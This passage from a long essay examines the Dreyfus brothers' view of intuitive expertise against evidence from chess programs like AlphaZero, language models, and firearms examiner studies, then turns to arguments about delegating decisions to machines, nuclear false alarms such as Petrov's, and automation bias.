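The Dreyfus brothers don't state either condition, but their account depends on both. Feelings about success and failure can improve a learner's responses only if the learner can tell which responses worked. A driver who skids learns of the mistake at once, but an admissions committee may not know for years whether the students it admitted did well, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

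Chess easily meets both conditions. The rules never change, a blunder usually loses material within a few moves, and players can review their games afterwards. This fits the evidence that strong players can choose good moves very quickly. But computers still beat them, so meeting the two conditions can make an intuition worth having without making it better than calculation.

Some doctors get much quicker feedback on their judgements than others. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds, while a doctor who sends someone home from an emergency department may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. Formulas also have a weaker record in diagnosis than the older psychological studies would suggest. In a 2015 systematic review, Sharon Sanders and colleagues compared diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' own judgement of the same conditions, and found that the rules were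 rarely better. Often one method missed fewer cases of disease while the other raised fewer false alarms, so which was better depended on which mistake would do more harm. The review is better evidence about diagnosis than an average over all kinds of prediction, and its results are considerably more favourable to doctors' judgement than Meehl's were to clinicians'.

Long-range political forecasting mostly fails both conditions. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that on average they did worse than simple statistical extrapolations. In a 2023 study, he and his colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also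 fell faster with time on the border question. Expert knowledge can therefore be useful even over decades. But a forecaster could learn from only two or three rounds of 25-year predictions in a career, so it is hard to see how anyone could develop reliable intuition about such questions.

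## What learned systems changed

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. No one gave it values for pieces such as the queen. It played 44 million games in nine hours, which gave it far more feedback than any forecaster or doctor receives. Its skill came from experience, as the Dreyfus brothers said an expert's does, so their objections to hand-written rules do not apply to it directly.

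### From a list of features to a network

Deep Blue's designers chose the features its evaluation function would detect, such as rooks on open files, and gave each one a value. Stockfish, which won a leading computer chess championship in 2016, worked in much the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it multiplied each hand-made feature by a weight and added up the results.

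A neural network takes a plain description of the board as its input instead of the list of features. The description has a 1 or a 0 for each type of piece on each square. These numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so their units can respond to patterns that nobody has described. The last layer produces the score.

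The weights start random. During training, the computer compares the network's score for a position with a target, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The targets can come from examples, such as positions that a stronger program has scored. They can also come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides and uses the results of the games.

Earlier chess programs had also learned to play, but they usually still relied on some knowledge supplied by their programmers. NeuroChess, for instance, fed 175 hand-made features into a network and won 13 percent of its games against an ordinary chess program. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a board-shaped grid for its input, without openings, piece values or human games.

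### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero improves by repeating four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, along with a predicted result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. The program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to a position it has not examined yet, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far and that it has seldom tried. The network scores the new position, and the program adds that score to the average for every move along the line.
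3. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. It then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the real results. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predicts a result of +0.1. The search tries the moves 200, 560 and 40 times, or in shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The program goes on to win the game. (These figures are made up.) The formula for the network's error is

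(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + π₃ log p₃),

where z is the real result, v the predicted one, π the search's shares and p the network's probabilities. A further term, which discourages very large weights, makes no difference here. The first part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is about 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares exactly. Training reduces both parts, so next time the network will give this position a higher score and the second move a higher probability.

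The loop works because the search usually improves on the network's first guess. Training the network to match the search's choices therefore improves its guesses, and the next search starts from those. The results of finished games keep the process from drifting away from what wins.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised processors generated games. One processor would have needed more than two years to do the same work. Chess also has a complete list of legal moves and an undisputed result, both of which are missing from the story about Jack's birthday, where Dreyfus thought the difficulty lay.

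### Fewer positions, better judged

| Program | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 match | 126 million |
| Stockfish 8 | 60 to 70 million |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 to 80,000 |

In their first match, over 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Many chess players thought the conditions unfair. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recalls complaints that AlphaZero ran on a "supercomputer" and that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions. (ChessBase gives the amount as 32 megabytes, whereas Silver and colleagues give it as one gigabyte.)

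DeepMind then ran a fairer and much longer match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that Stockfish used the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship, and that each game allowed three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, scoring about 57 percent of the points. According to chess24, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost with a thirtieth.

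Comparing positions per second shows that better scoring can replace a great deal of search, but it is a poor way to compare total calculation, because running a large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's features. AlphaZero's search method also suits a network because it averages the scores of many positions, and their errors tend to cancel out. Minimax relies on the single best line for each side, so one badly mistaken score can reach the top of the tree and decide the move.

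AlphaZero's network suggests a few promising moves and its search examines them, rather like the chess master in *Mind Over Machine*, who calculated to check an intuition. The search still examines tens of thousands of positions per move, while a grandmaster examines perhaps hundreds. Stockfish's developers have since added a neural network to their program but kept its alpha-beta search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the 2025 version of Stockfish the strongest chess program available.

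### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took ten million games from Lichess, a chess website, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion moves, each labelled with an estimated chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict the labels. It had about 270 million adjustable weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

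The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

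Two of its failures are easier to explain. A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would cause a third repetition. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves looks no better than one in five, and the program can switch between plans until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by consulting Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 percent, so the player that earned the rating did occasionally use a search engine.

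The training labels came from Stockfish's search, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The experiment shows that a machine can play very well without calculating during the game, though a great deal of calculation went into its training. Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm and say this method is unlikely to produce a player much better than the program that supplied the labels.

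The approximation is also incomplete. In tournaments between the programs, Stockfish was 412 rating points stronger at the speed it had used for labelling, so the network would expect to score about 9 percent against it. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, show a similar gap with and without search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
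| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

These two learned from self-play, so Stockfish did not label their positions, but search chose the moves in their training games. A newer Leela network also plays without search at what *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls grandmaster level. (Its 5–0 win over a player rated just above 2100 is not much evidence of that, since grandmasters are far stronger.)

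This is evidence against the claim that strong play always requires step-by-step calculation at the board, and it supports the Dreyfus brothers' description of a grandmaster who sees the move at once fairly well. It does not show that a human or machine could reach that level without any calculation during learning. Human players also spend years analysing positions before they can play well at five seconds a move.

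### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DENDRAL's programmers had questioned chemists to get knowledge into a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer knowledge from a machine to people. They looked for patterns in the internal numbers of AlphaZero's neural network that corresponded to ideas about how to play, without deciding beforehand what those ideas were. They kept the patterns that seemed new to human chess and possible to teach.

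None of these ideas had a name or a definition, so the researchers taught them by example. They chose positions in which an idea mattered a great deal, used them as puzzles, and paired each with AlphaZero's solution. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers to others, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better after studying the answers.

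Schut and colleagues call the test preliminary. It compared the scores of only four players before and after the teaching, so it is hard to tell whether they had learned a particular idea or had just got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of what a network has learned. The teaching method also fits the brothers' account, since the grandmasters learned from cases without anyone having to state a rule.

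### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus took neural networks seriously. Frank Rosenblatt had built simple ones in the 1950s, but most researchers abandoned the approach after Minsky and Papert published a book attacking it in 1969. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in 1988 that the book had proved much less than people thought, because its mathematics covered only single-layer networks. They agreed with Rosenblatt that intelligent behaviour would be very hard to specify formally, and that building something that could learn it might be easier.

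They also argued that if networks with several layers worked, people would have to give up the philosophical belief that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world. People might even have to ask whether there is a theory of everyday life to find. But the brothers did not predict success, and wrote that the approach might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

Their main worry was generalisation. A network is useful only if it treats new cases like the old ones they resemble, and someone has to decide what counts as a resemblance. The same problem arises in intelligence tests that include questions about how a sequence such as 1, 2, 4 continues. The next number could be 8, if each number is double the last, or 7, if the steps grow by one. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable, but a network might not. Its designer could not really call the other answer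 a mistake, because the network may have been following a different pattern.

The brothers later illustrated this with a story about an army network that learned to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had all come from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story is probably a legend, but the chess network that failed to finish a won game made the same kind of mistake. Its training labels gave a checkmate in three and a checkmate in five the same value. The network's strength also drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which keeps the rules but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, whereas a grandmaster would still play at grandmaster level.

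A designer can prevent some odd generalisations by restricting what the network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the designer would then be supplying the intelligence, and only for situations the designer had considered in advance. They suggested that a network might need a structure like the brain's to share people's sense of what is appropriate. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that could be hurt.

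Dreyfus (1992) reached much the same conclusion in a new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, an updated edition of his 1972 book. He argued that a learning machine would have to share enough of people's concerns and physical make-up to generalise as they do, and he thought building such a machine was about as unlikely as putting human understanding into symbols. The Dreyfus brothers' one practical suggestion was to train networks the way they thought people learn, starting with facts and rules and moving on to responses to whole situations.

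### Do language models prove him right?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Nobody gives it a rule about second kites, but current models can easily identify which kite Janet will have to take back, though the example is famous enough that it may have appeared in their training text. Their success has revived the argument over Dreyfus, and both sides can cite his writings.

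The argument that language models confirm Hubert Dreyfus's view starts from the failure of hand-coded knowledge. Researchers spent decades writing down everyday knowledge, most thoroughly in Cyc, without producing a program that could use it flexibly. Systems that learned from examples then did much better, and no programmer had to decide which facts about birthdays, for instance, were relevant. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had said in 1988 that such a result would count against the whole tradition of looking for a theory behind every skill.

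The argument that language models refute Hubert Dreyfus rests on their lack of a body. They have no childhood, do not get hungry and cannot be hurt. A driver's fright after a near miss, which Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought essential to becoming an expert, has no obvious counterpart in predicting words. If such a system can follow a story, then understanding one does not require a body or emotional involvement, at least as far as anyone can tell from its answers.

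A defender of Dreyfus can reply that people with bodies wrote the text a language model learns from. The model would then get its sense of what matters second hand, from millions of writers who knew what it is like to be hungry or to receive an unwanted present. This may well be true. The defender can then keep Dreyfus's idea that relevance comes from human life, but must give up his claim that a machine would have to take part in that life to learn it.

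Another reply is that the models only appear to understand. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid (2024) argue that modern systems come close to showing the abilities Dreyfus said they would lack, but in an "almost imposter-type way", by predicting what they should do without knowing what they are doing. They conclude that his arguments are still relevant. Their examples are not very convincing, however. One is a voice assistant that answers a question about traffic, which takes little more than a location and live data. They also admit that common sense has no agreed definition and that Dreyfus's claims can be read in many ways, which makes it hard to say what would disprove his claims.

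This reply does not fit Dreyfus's position very well either, since he had agreed with Dennett that a machine should be judged by its performance. A test of his view should therefore measure how well models handle unfamiliar situations. The chess network played worse from shuffled starting positions, which shows why such tests matter, though results from a network trained only on chess may not apply to language models.

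Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written common sense has held up well. He seems to have been wrong that using language competently requires a body. His worry about generalisation is harder to settle, because a model can answer thousands of questions as a person would and then get the next one wrong for reasons that wouldn't mislead a person.

### Reading a rule and inferring a reason

When XCON put a disk drive in the wrong cabinet, an engineer could look for the rule responsible, read its conditions and add the missing one. This could be slow, but each rule was a sentence about disk drives and cabinets, so a specialist who knew nothing about programming could say what was wrong with it.

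A network has no such sentence to correct. If it misjudges a position, its developers can train it on more examples, but this changes weights that also affect other positions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noticed the problem in a small network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units corresponded roughly to features people would use, such as nationality or generation, but most had no interpretation anyone could put into words. They added that teaching a network one more association could change what some of its existing units responded to. An accurate explanation of a network might therefore become outdated after further training.

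Researchers have to infer a network's reasons, much as psychologists do with people, although researchers can measure every unit in the network. In one method, called probing, a researcher records the network's internal activity on many positions and checks whether a simple formula can predict from it something people care about, such as king safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that this works for many human chess concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

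Successful probing shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network used it to choose its move. A probe can find only ideas that the researcher thought to look for, so Schut and colleagues needed a different method to find new ideas.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but those steps may not be the ones that determined the answer, because the model produces them in the same way as any other text. By contrast, when a doctor asked MYCIN to justify its advice, the program could list the rules that had produced it, and the doctor could disagree with a particular one.

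## The case against handing judgement to machines

A doctor who disagreed with one of MYCIN's rules could ignore its advice, because the doctor still made the decision. Letting a machine decide is a bigger step, and people object to it for four different reasons:

- The machine judges worse than a person would.
- People who rely on it lose their own expertise.
- Nobody answers for its mistakes.
- Some decisions are wrong to delegate, however well the machine performs.

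A better machine would resolve the complaint that machines judge badly, but people would also rely on it more and might lose their skills faster. Someone would still have to take responsibility for its remaining mistakes, and it might still be wrong to let it decide at all.

### The witness who has no doubt

The Dreyfus brothers were mainly worried about expertise, and their warning applies even where no machine is involved. They argue that when several people share a decision, or when it affects the public, institutions want explicit reasons that everyone can examine one at a time. Experts are bad at giving these, because with experience they pay less attention to the separate elements of a situation. An institution that insists on such reasons will come to favour people who can produce them over people who judge well.

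Their example is a ballistics expert in court. Suppose he testifies only that he has seen thousands of bullets and the barrels that fired them, and has no doubt that this bullet came from this gun. The opposing lawyer will ridicule him and the jury will ignore him. He therefore has to talk about individual marks and the principles connecting them, although this is not how he reached his conclusion. The brothers think that courts end up ignoring some wise and honest experts, while lawyers seek out people who are merely good at testifying. They find it ironic that judges expect this of witnesses, since judges rarely explain why they chose one precedent over another. (That is an exaggeration. Judges often publish their reasons for following or setting aside an earlier case, and a higher court can overrule them.)

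The brothers accept that institutions have good reasons for wanting explicit arguments. They give no evidence of how often courts prefer the worse expert, and their example depends on the witness being right.

### How often firearms examiners are wrong

A firearms examiner fires test shots from a suspect's gun and uses a microscope to compare the marks on the fired bullets and cartridge cases with those on a bullet or case from the crime scene. Under the profession's own standard, the examiner can declare a match if the marks are in "sufficient agreement", and decides how much agreement is sufficient based on training and experience. The brothers were therefore right that stated rules do not settle whether the marks match.

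But in real cases examiners seldom get the clear feedback that makes intuition worth trusting. A conviction does not confirm a match, because the jury may have relied on that match to convict.

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence. It looked for studies in which researchers give examiners samples from known guns and count the wrong answers. It found only one suitably designed study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, and concluded that nobody had yet properly established the method's validity.

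In the Ames study, 218 examiners made about 2,180 comparisons of cartridge cases that came from different guns. They wrongly declared 22 matches and called about a third of the comparisons inconclusive. They were wrong in about one in 66 of the comparisons where they reached a conclusion. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 mistakes, so a court would want to know whether its witness was one of them.

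A match with that error rate is still strong evidence, but it leaves room for doubt. If police compared a cartridge case with 20 guns, none of which had fired it, and the examiner gave a definite answer each time, the chance of at least one false match would be about 26 percent.

In a later study, the FBI and the Ames Laboratory tested 173 examiners and found false matches in about 0.7 percent of bullet comparisons and 0.9 percent of cartridge case comparisons. Critics object that the examiners called many comparisons inconclusive, and that counting those answers as acceptable understates the error rate. In 2023, Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun.

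In these studies, researchers checked whether the examiners' answers were right and did not require them to state their rules, which is fair to experts who know more than they can explain. The brothers complained that juries ignore a witness's "past record", but their witness offers only his experience. Having examined thousands of bullets is not a record unless somebody has checked the answers. Testing experts would address the brothers' worry better, because courts would not have to choose between experts who explain themselves well and experts who are merely confident.

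### Records and reasons

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that only evidence can show how well a computer decides. He thought it was still unknown whether computers would match people at most kinds of decision, and he criticised Newell and Simon for confidently predicting that they would and Hubert Dreyfus for confidently denying it.

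What counts as evidence depends on the decision. Some decisions, such as which horse to bet on, have clear standards. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Other decisions have what Moor calls fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so one has to look at the professor's reasons for them. Whether a bullet came from a particular gun has a definite answer, so by this test the ballistics witness should show the court a track record.

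Moor thought a computer could also be shown to be competent under fuzzy standards. Experts disagree about the right treatment for some infections, but MYCIN could give its reasons, and in a preliminary evaluation experts accepted 75 percent of its recommendations. Judging a program by its reasons works less well for a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer.

Moor also warned against accepting a decision because "the computer says so". In his example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, but the computer only identified the employees who had been there for the shortest time. Managers made the decision, and attributing it to the computer let them avoid responsibility.

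The claim that machines judge badly needs to be tested one task at a time. The record of formulas against clinicians in prediction is already evidence against the claim that machines judge badly in general.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that a computer's good record was irrelevant to whether it should be given certain tasks. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should not hand certain tasks to computers. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples.

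In the book, Weizenbaum attacked a question he attributed to John McCarthy: what does a judge know that we cannot tell a computer? He called even asking it a "monstrous obscenity". He accepted that a computer might reach some "correct" decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In what seems to be an early draft of a hostile review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so that it was hard to tell what he thought. In a later version, McCarthy took him to be claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and said he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that a computer learns from a different kind of experience than people do, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns.

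He also wrote that although surgeons have to treat a body as an object while they cut it, nobody should lead patients to see themselves as objects. He feared that automated therapy would do that, even if it relieved their symptoms. A lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but it does terrible harm.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that a lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality, so a proper test of a treatment would already count the harm that worried Weizenbaum. Against the claim about alien experience, he pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This is not a close parallel, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies, needs and families. McCarthy conceded some points and thought work on a computer psychotherapist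 was premature, but he wanted a definition of "obscenity" and asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing it.

It was a fair question, and Weizenbaum's response to the review does not give a usable test. Much of his case against automated therapy is a prediction about its effects on patients, which researchers could check. But no trial could settle his belief that treating someone as less than a whole person is wrong whatever the results. That belief might well rule out some uses of machines, but it does not show which ones, since a hurried doctor or someone sending a form letter can treat people this way too.

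Two of DENDRAL's makers, Lederberg and Buchanan (1976), were more sympathetic than McCarthy in their separate reviews, both titled *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Lederberg found "well-reasoned analysis" and "passionate pleading" in the book. Buchanan thought even readers who already understood computers could benefit from its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

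### Who chooses the goals?

Moor replied to Weizenbaum that an outsider can still be competent. A visiting physician may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer can be good at choosing antibiotics even though it never catches an infection. This argument is convincing for choosing antibiotics but less so for sentencing criminals. A sentence also expresses a community's condemnation, which an outsider may not be able to do, however well informed.

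Moor then considered three possible limits on what computers may decide, and rejected each one with a counterexample:

| Proposed rule: computers should never make decisions that people | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| want to make themselves | A medical program that saves many more lives than doctors do |
| can make better | Work so dangerous or tedious that sparing people is worth some loss of quality |
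| cannot override | Computer-driven cars, if accidents soar whenever people take over |

His own rule was that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He would let computers make other decisions if that served those goals better.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, doubts that anyone can draw this line. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that values are too intertwined with a computer's decisions for people to keep the choice of values to themselves. A program might, for example, recommend treatment whenever the chance of a disease exceeds some threshold. Setting the threshold at 10 percent instead of 30 means accepting more needless treatment in order to miss fewer cases, which is a choice between two harms even if it looks like a technical setting. People can make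 this choice openly if somebody notices it. That is much harder with a network whose training settled thousands of such trade-offs without anyone listing them.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, distinguishes reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Reckoning and Judgment*, his abstract for a talk on the same theme, defines reckoning as "the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at" and judgment as deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith counts what neural networks do as reckoning too, so his objection covers more than the Dreyfus brothers' case against hand-written rules. For him, the difference lies in what a thinker is committed to rather than in skill.

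In one of Smith's examples, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick plugged into it. Someone swaps the stick for another just before the command runs, and the computer copies the file anyway. It can't distinguish the particular stick the user meant from "whatever is in the slot". A person could also miss the swap, but would understand that it mattered. In Smith's view, judgment requires knowing that one's picture of the world is only a picture, and deferring to the world when the two differ.

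This is hard to turn into a test. A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could then forge it. drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a largely sympathetic review of the book, complains that it is hard to tell whether Smith is sketching a specific mechanism or describing a broad vision. Smith also wants "judgment" to include wisdom and even virtue, which many human decision-makers lack. His distinction is more useful as advice about what to delegate. If a task can go badly wrong when the world stops matching the program's description of it, someone has to be able to notice the mismatch.

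### Who answers for a mistake?

Moor pointed out that one cannot sue a computer. A computer can cause harm but is not legally or morally responsible for it, so the people who use it have to keep asking how good it is and why they are using it. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

Responsibility is hard to trace because so many people contribute to a program. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a public that wants peace and a president who thinks this requires a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Further down the chain, engineers specify circuits, and a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. If the program does what the technician intended and still causes a disaster, it is not clear whose intentions it should have carried out.

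Legislators can deal with part of this by deciding in advance who pays, for example the hospital that installs a medical program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also raises the question of whether letting a computer decide may itself be negligent. If so, the person who delegated the decision is answerable for doing so, even when nobody can explain the decision.

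Besides compensation, people want an explanation and some assurance that whoever made the mistake has learned from it. Dreyfus argued that people who accept responsibility for their mistakes will avoid more of them than people who look for foolproof rules. This fits his view that experts learn by feeling their failures. But an expert who cannot say how he reached a decision is not much easier to question than a neural network, so the demand for accountability counts against unexplained intuition as well as unexplained machines.

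### The case for letting the machine decide

The best argument for delegation is that refusing it can harm the people a decision affects. If careful tests show that a program would save more patients than doctors do, more patients will die if it isn't used, even though nobody can name which ones. Moor thought that some of the most humane decisions might one day come from nonhuman decision-makers.

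A program can also be more consistent. Unless its designers have built in chance, it gives the same answer to the same facts whichever official is on duty. It does not get tired, and it is fast, which matters to someone waiting for treatment or money.

An auditor can run a thousand applications through a program, change only the applicants' names, and run them again. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would notice the repetition or remember the first answer. The test works even on a network that nobody can explain, as long as its owner gives the auditor access.

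A program cannot show favouritism as easily as an official can, since it has no record that an applicant is the mayor's cousin unless someone enters that fact. It can still repeat old favouritism if it was trained on past decisions, or if it uses facts that stand in for class or race. A faulty program also harms more people than one unfair official does, because its effects are not confined to a single office, as several governments discovered when they automated decisions about benefits.

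These advantages are greatest when decisions are numerous, similar and reversible. People can then see mistakes in the results and correct them. Decisions about nuclear warnings are none of these, but they must be made extremely quickly.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Officers quickly doubted the report because the system was new, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

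*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes two later false alarms. In November 1979, someone loaded a tape of a simulated attack into a computer mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off during the six-minute alert. The second false alarm, in June 1980, involved a computer that constantly sent test messages in the same form as real warnings, except that they gave the number of approaching missiles as zero. A faulty chip replaced the zero with random digits, which made a routine test look like an attack.

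About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. But the duty officers saw that the numbers followed no logical pattern and that different command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. Borning judged that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had time to notice the error and the procedures required radar to confirm the satellite reports. He expected officers to be much less ready to dismiss a warning during a crisis.

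Some strategists wanted to reduce that time further. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. As missiles became more accurate, each side feared losing its land-based missiles before it could launch them. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country would fire when its sensors reported an attack, before any warhead landed. Smith wrote in 1985 that computers in some proposed systems would decide within seconds, with no time for anyone to intervene.

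Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, sued the US defence secretary to stop launch on warning. In the appeal hearing, the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer said he wanted the court to declare the capability to launch on warning unconstitutional. Neither the trial court nor the appeals court decided whether a computer may start a war. The trial court had dismissed the case as a political question, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy.

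Computer scientists also argued about whether anyone could make such a system safe. One hope was program verification, which uses mathematics to prove a program correct. Smith pointed out that a proof shows only that the program matches its designers' model of the world. The 1960 system could have been proved correct and still have reported the moon as an attack, because the moon was not in the model. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* goes further and claims that nobody can ever build a computer that makes this decision reliably.

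Smith's argument does not show that officers would be more reliable, because he says himself that people also think with incomplete models. People usually cope because they learn from small mistakes before they make a large one. Neither the officers nor the computers could learn to recognise a nuclear attack in this way. But the officers did know many things unrelated to radar, such as where Khrushchev was that week, and nobody had needed to list these beforehand as relevant.

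(The alternative to a computer isn't always a person. Leveson (2020), who studies the safety of complex systems, credits the prevention of accidental nuclear detonations largely to simple mechanical devices.)

### What Petrov's decision proves

The most famous case came on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow, saw his satellite system report one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The story became public only after the Cold War, and Borning, writing in 1987, could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever had such failures.

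Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain, but he also gave reasons. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The case supports having someone who is free to doubt the display, but it does not clearly support intuition over calculation, because a programmer could have turned at least the first and last of these reasons into rules.

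Petrov's decision proves that a person can catch a dangerous error that a machine has missed. One success cannot show how often people would do so, and if someone had believed a false alarm, there might be nobody left to record the mistake. Petrov also did not control any missiles, so his superiors might have dismissed the alarm even if he had believed it. Three and a half weeks earlier, people in Soviet air defence had decided to shoot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, although they had had more than two hours to identify it.

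Governments have since promised to keep people in charge. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement includes a way to check that a government is complying. The joint statement covers only the decision, not the warning that leads to it. Borning had already noted that as armed forces used computers to combine more data into a single picture, people had less time to check the result. A president could therefore have full control of the decision but only a few minutes to make it, using a picture that a computer had put together.

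## What relying on machine advice does to human skill

Someone who checks a machine's work has to be skilled enough to notice when it is wrong. The Dreyfus brothers predicted that people would gradually lose such skill by trusting calculation too much. There is now some evidence on this prediction, mostly from medicine, aviation, education and the board game Go.

Relying on a machine can do more than one kind of damage. Suppose a doctor uses a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. If she accepts one of its mistakes although the scan clearly shows otherwise, she has shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. She may be as skilled as before but have stopped looking. If she can no longer find the spots unaided, as she once could, she has lost a skill, which is what people usually mean by deskilling. A trainee who uses the program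 from the first day may never acquire the skill.

Researchers can detect automation bias in an afternoon's experiment. To detect a lost skill, they have to test people unaided before and after they start using the machine. They need a comparison group that learned without the machine to detect a skill that never formed.

### False alarms and missed problems

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on false advice, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire. In an omission error, a person misses a real problem because the machine did not point it out.

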